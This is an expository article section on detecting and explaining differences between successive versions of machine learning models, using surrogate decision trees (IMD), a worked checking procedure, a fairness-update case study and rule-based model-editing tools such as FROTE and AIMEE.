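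### Successive versions and the reliability of surrogates

Of these experiments, only the planted-change test compares two versions of the same type of model. Each of the 26 pairs in the main benchmark combines two different types, such as a neural network and a decision tree, trained on the same data. Models of different types may differ in ways that an old and a new version of one model do not.

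Rida and colleagues compared successive versions of a model when they tested direct trees on retrained random forests. Shorter descriptions captured less of a subtle change. After slight noise in the electricity data, a tree with at least 0.1% of the cases in each leaf had about 32 rules and a recall of 0.40. With a minimum of 1%, it had two rules and a recall of 0.25, and with 10% it had no rules. When the researchers shuffled feature values, however, an unrestricted tree with 550 rules had no better recall than the tree with 30.

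*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a later paper, studied surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates had high fidelity but did not reproduce the accuracy gains that set the network apart from simpler models, and several predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. IMD uses trees as surrogates for classifiers, but the problem is similar, because a surrogate can match a model almost everywhere and still miss the part that makes it different.

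A surrogate may also match a model's outputs while using different features. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of making a random forest readable, on 67 real datasets and 11 simulated ones. One was an ordinary decision tree fitted to the forest's outputs, much like each surrogate in the separate-surrogate approach. It was among the better methods for classification, particularly on large datasets, though no method was best on every measure. In one simulation, the method that matched the forest's outputs most closely used quite different features from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

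This weakens the argument that the joint tree reflects the models' own logic. Haldar and colleagues support that argument only with pairs of decision trees, as in the mushroom example, and these are the models a tree can most naturally imitate. Two models can also produce the same output for different reasons. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, describes a person whom a decision tree and an XGBoost model both correctly place in the higher income group. The rule from the tree and the rule from XGBoost's surrogate use different features. IMD compares only outputs, so it would record no difference for this person.

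Decision trees can also change a lot when the training data change slightly. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, therefore treat stability as a requirement for surrogates, alongside fidelity and simplicity. They fit two trees to slightly different data and measure how often the trees agree on whether a pair of cases belongs in the same leaf. Haldar and colleagues report no such measure for their rules, but the rules' scores vary considerably between the five random splits. For one pair of models on a dataset of banknotes, recall averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

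Deeper surrogate trees have higher fidelity but produce more complicated rules, as *ReasonX* also notes. In principle a surrogate could be exact. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted model can be converted into a single decision tree with identical outputs. Two exact surrogates would miss no disagreements, but they could be far too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Users of IMD therefore have to estimate fidelity from a sample, which may not include rare disagreements.

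Haldar and colleagues measured readability by counting rules and conditions, without testing whether people could use the rules. *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, 2025) reports user studies of SLED, a method that describes differences in prose. The studies found a simulatability of 63.5%, which usually means how often people can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation. On text and structured data, SLED's explanations were 18–24% more faithful than those of the strongest alternatives tested.

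## Checking a model update, and the tools Daly's group built around it

Haldar and colleagues' definitions and experiments supply the parts of a routine for checking an update, though the paper does not set one out. The rules often miss more than half of the disagreements, so a check has to measure how many they miss.

### A checking procedure

1. Keep the old version running alongside the new one. The check uses only their predictions, so a customer can do it without seeing inside either model.
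2. Collect a representative sample of recent inputs. They do not need correct answers.
3. Run both versions on every input and count how often they disagree.
4. Hold out about 30% of the inputs, and build the joint surrogate tree from the rest.
5. Apply the difference rules to the held-out inputs, and calculate precision and recall.
6. Read the rules, and find out which version is right on some of the cases they cover.
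7. Examine the disagreements that no rule covers.

The sample should contain only inputs that neither version saw in training. Many models reproduce their training labels almost perfectly, so two of them will agree more often on training data than on new cases. Haldar and colleagues sampled from whole datasets, including rows the models had trained on, so their disagreement rates may be lower than a user would find in practice.

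Two versions of a model can still disagree on some inputs when a sample shows no disagreements. If they disagree on a share d of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement among n random inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. Finding no disagreements in a sample of 1,000 therefore makes a disagreement rate above 0.3% unlikely, but a lower rate could still affect many cases at a large hospital or bank.

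Suppose a bank runs both versions of a loan model on 10,000 recent applications, and they disagree on 8%. The 3,000 held-out applications then contain about 240 disagreements. If the rules flag 150 held-out applications and the models disagree on 96 of these, precision is 96/150 = 0.64 and recall is 96/240 = 0.40.

The reliability of the recall figure depends on the number of held-out disagreements, m, and not on the total number of inputs. Its standard error is roughly

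√(r(1 − r)/m),

where r is the measured recall. For the bank this is 0.03, so the true recall probably lies between 0.34 and 0.46. With only ten held-out disagreements, the same measured recall would be compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Each difference rule also gives the direction of the change, such as "the old version rejects and the new one approves". To learn which version is right, the bank needs correct answers only for the cases the rules cover, but it may not have them. Nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank refused, so past records cannot show which version is right when only the new one approves. A hospital can often get the correct answers, because it can look up a patient's final diagnosis whatever the model predicted.

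In the bank's sample, 144 disagreements fall outside every rule. A reviewer can sort them by direction and look for shared features, or build a deeper tree. A reviewer who changes the tree after looking at these cases needs to measure recall again on fresh inputs, because the new tree may fit these cases better than it fits others.

### The open-source version

Trusted-AI's *AI Explainability Toolkit v0.3.0* added IMD to AIX360, an open-source Python library of explanation methods. According to the release notes, IMD works on tabular data with numerical and categorical features. It requires training data and an interface that returns each model's predictions. Under the paper's definitions, the inputs need only be representative, so recent unlabelled cases should work better than the training data.

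Version 0.3.0 is also the newest on the project's releases page, so IMD has had no official update since its first release. This suggests little active maintenance, although developers can fix code without publishing a new version. The release notes list Python 3.10 compatibility for most algorithms, and Haldar and colleagues ran their experiments on Python 3.8 and scikit-learn 1.1.1, so a new user may have to recreate an older software environment.

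### An advertising model before and after bias mitigation

Haldar and colleagues demonstrate IMD on one practical update, a change intended to make an advertising model fairer. The model predicts which people will "convert", or interact with an advertisement. The data are synthetic, generated from a real campaign.

They first ran an algorithm that searches for groups whose predictions differ most from what really happened. It picked out people who do not own their homes, for whom the model predicted considerably more conversions than occurred. The researchers then measured the imbalance with the disparate impact ratio, which here is

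share of homeowners predicted to convert ÷ share of non-homeowners predicted to convert.

The ratio was 0.48, so the model predicted conversion about half as often for homeowners as for non-homeowners. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

To correct this, the researchers applied reject option classification, which changes a model's predictions without retraining it. For people whose scores fall in an uncertain band around the decision threshold, the technique gives the favourable prediction to those in the disadvantaged group, here homeowners, and the unfavourable one to everybody else. The update succeeded by two measures. The ratio rose to 1.1, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people who convert and on people who do not, fell only from 0.5723 to 0.568.

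The joint tree for the two versions splits first on home ownership. Among non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, it shows some groups for whom the new version predicts conversions and the old one does not. The old version already predicted too many conversions for non-homeowners, so the update seems to have made that problem worse for some of them.

The disparate impact ratio can hide such a change because it depends only on totals. Suppose the old version predicts conversion for 500 of 1,000 non-homeowners and the new version for 400. The ratio is the same whether the update removed 100 predicted conversions and added none, or removed 200 and added 100 for other non-homeowners.

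The finding is also puzzling because reject option classification, as Haldar and colleagues describe it, can only take predicted conversions away from non-homeowners. They do not explain where the new ones come from. The software may also have lowered the decision threshold, adding predicted conversions for people who had scored just below the old one. Or the tree may be partly wrong; the case study gives no precision or recall for its rules. An auditor could check by running both versions on non-homeowners outside the age range and counting the new predicted conversions.

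The auditor would then have a specific group to investigate, and could compare the new predictions with the group's actual conversions. The old predictions are a poor guide to which version is right, because both versions have a balanced accuracy only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A single demonstration on synthetic data cannot show how often IMD finds side effects like this one. Haldar and colleagues do not give the size of the affected group or test whether a direct tree would also have found it. They had also identified non-homeowners as the group to watch before they built their tree.

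### Editing a model with rules

People also change models deliberately, and Daly has worked on several tools that let them do so through rules. The tools all start from a policy change for which no training data exist yet. For example, a lender might lower its minimum age for a type of loan while all its records reflect the old limit.

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, handle this with an "overlay" that leaves the model unchanged. The user sees a prediction with a rule that explains it, such as "approve if age is over 30, income is over 50,000 and education is a master's degree", and changes the age threshold from 30 to 26. When a 28-year-old applicant meets the edited rule, the overlay changes the age to 31 and runs the model again. The model still uses the applicant's other details, so it may reject the loan for another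 reason. Users who need strict compliance can have the overlay return their rule's label instead.

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four datasets with simulated users, whose corrections came from rules fitted to all the data. The version that reruns the model on an altered input usually improved accuracy between retrainings. Strict rules did better on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules decide the outcome, and when the underlying model had been trained on only 2% of the data and had learned too little for an altered input to help. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the data used to fit the simulated users' rules included the test cases.

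*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which Daly co-wrote, changes a model's training data to make the model follow the user's rule. The method can first relabel existing cases that contradict the rule. It then invents new cases by picking a real case that the rule covers, finding a similar one, and choosing values between the two. For example, it might use applicants aged 27 and 29 to invent one aged 28. Each invented case gets the label that the rule requires. After adding a batch, the method retrains the model. It keeps the batch only if the model improves on a score that combines how well it follows the rule where the rule applies and how well it predicts everywhere else.

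In tests on eight datasets, adding invented cases worked better than relabelling alone, especially when the training data had few or no cases under the rule. Alkan and colleagues also compared FROTE with the overlay. For a logistic regression on the breast cancer data, FROTE raised the combined score by 0.030, while the overlay lowered it by 0.008 when it consulted the model and by 0.237 when it applied the rules strictly. The researchers made the users' rules by randomly altering existing ones, so many were far from anything the model had learned. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the overlay would perform on small adjustments to a threshold, which it is suited to.

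The overlay alters only inputs that fall between the old rule and the new one, so a lender that lowers an age limit from 30 to 26 knows which applicants the edit can affect. Retraining makes this harder to know because it may change the model's decisions about anyone. Alkan and colleagues found no significant loss of F1 on cases outside the rules, but a retrained model could still make new errors on those cases while its F1 stays stable.

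A comparison of the two versions can separate intended changes from side effects. If R is the set of inputs that the user's rule covers, disagreements inside R are mostly what the user asked for, and the share of inputs with an unintended change is

P(M1(x) ≠ M2(x) and x is outside R).

Difference rules for the inputs outside R would describe who these people are.

The group combined editing and comparison in a tool called AIMEE, the AI Model Explorer and Editor. *AIMEE* (2022) describes a process in which a user edits a model's rules, the tool relabels and invents training cases, and the model is retrained. The tool then displays a readable comparison of the old and new models so the user can see whether the edit had the intended effect.

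Other editing tools may give less feedback. In a study for *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants built and edited rules in a basic editor that showed an accuracy indicator, which does not show which cases an edit makes worse.

### Choosing between ways to reduce bias

The advertising case involved one mitigation method, but developers usually have several to choose from. Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation*, demonstrate a tool that compares them by their effects on people. The user uploads a dataset and chooses the methods to consider, and the tool builds one optimized model for each. It then sorts people into four groups:

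- those whose outcome every method leaves unchanged
- those whose outcome every method changes for the better
- those whose outcome every method changes for the worse
- those for whom the methods give different results

For each group on which the methods agree, the tool shows a typical member, illustrated with a computer-generated portrait. This is meant to make users think about their judgments instead of clicking through them. Users then say what outcome they would expect for sample cases where the methods conflict, and the tool recommends the method that best matches their answers. It can also use the answers to search for a better model.

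The typical person could be misleading because the tool builds each one from the attributes most common in the group, which do not always occur together. If 60% of a group are women, 60% are over 50 and 60% rent their homes, the group may contain no women over 50 who rent. A difference rule avoids this problem because all its conditions must hold for the same person.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues demonstrate their tool but report no test of whether it leads to better choices. The tool and IMD would complement each other. In the advertising case, the tool's four groups would show how many people gained or lost a predicted conversion, and IMD's joint tree would describe those people.

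### How people respond to changed models

Instead of running their own user study, Haldar and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani in which people could use a surrogate tree to predict a complex model's output. A joint tree takes more work to read than that single-model tree, because the reader has to follow two models past each divergence point.

The closest evidence from Daly's own line of work is *AIMEE* (2023), which reports two exploratory user studies of the editor with 23 participants in total. Participants interpreted the rules correctly and described how rules helped, how they did not, and how they might support collaboration. This makes it more plausible that developers can read difference rules, which have the same form. The studies do not show whether reading them helps anyone catch a harmful update.

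People may not notice a model update unless someone tells them. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) gave online participants eight old photographs and asked them to find other pictures of each person in face recognition search results. The researchers didn't tell participants that the system switched at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021, and the participants had difficulty noticing the changes. The researchers also asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits, to keep diaries for two weeks. These users knew about both models and could switch between them, yet developed conflicting theories about how the two differed.

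In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied what happens when a model's explanations change. Mechanical Turk workers made a series of decisions with help from a model that was updated partway through. All workers received the same recommendations, but the new explanations closely resembled the old ones for some workers and barely resembled them for others. One experiment was about poisonous mushrooms, which most people know little about, and the other was about loan defaults, where people have more idea of what to expect.

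Workers noticed the new explanations in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often workers followed the model's advice. In the loan experiment, workers' reported trust in the model and satisfaction with it did change, depending on whether the new explanations fitted what people already believed about loans better or worse than the old ones had.

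Difference rules could sway a reviewer in the same way, leading them to approve an update because its rules sound sensible. The participants were laypeople using a model, not developers deciding whether to release one, so the effect on an expert reviewer may be weaker. Checking a sample of cases under each rule, as in step 6 of the procedure, would guard against this mistake.

### Text, images and language models

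People can understand a difference rule only if they can understand the features it uses. A doctor can interpret "age over 60" but not a condition on the brightness of a single pixel. Haldar and colleagues therefore left images and language as open problems. FROTE, by Alkan and colleagues, has the same limitation, and they suggest that rules for images could refer to recognizable segments of a picture.

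Language models raise a further difficulty because they produce free text, and two versions rarely answer in exactly the same words. The dissimilarity used for classifiers would therefore equal 1 for almost every question. A user would first have to reduce each answer to a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or "answered" or "refused". IMD could then compare the labels, using readable features of each question such as its subject, length and language. The rules could mention only the features someone had included, and any labelling errors would create false disagreements or hide real ones.

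Most recent work on language model updates, including the 2026 studies by Kübler and colleagues and by Sheng and Lu, does not describe the affected questions in general terms. Malladi's SLED (2025) comes closer because it uses prose to describe differences.

A prose description can express patterns that no list of conditions on fixed features could, but it is harder to check. A computer can apply the rule "age over 60 and no pension" to thousands of cases and calculate its precision and recall. To check a description such as "the new version is more cautious about medical questions", a person or another model must first decide which questions are medical and which answers are cautious.
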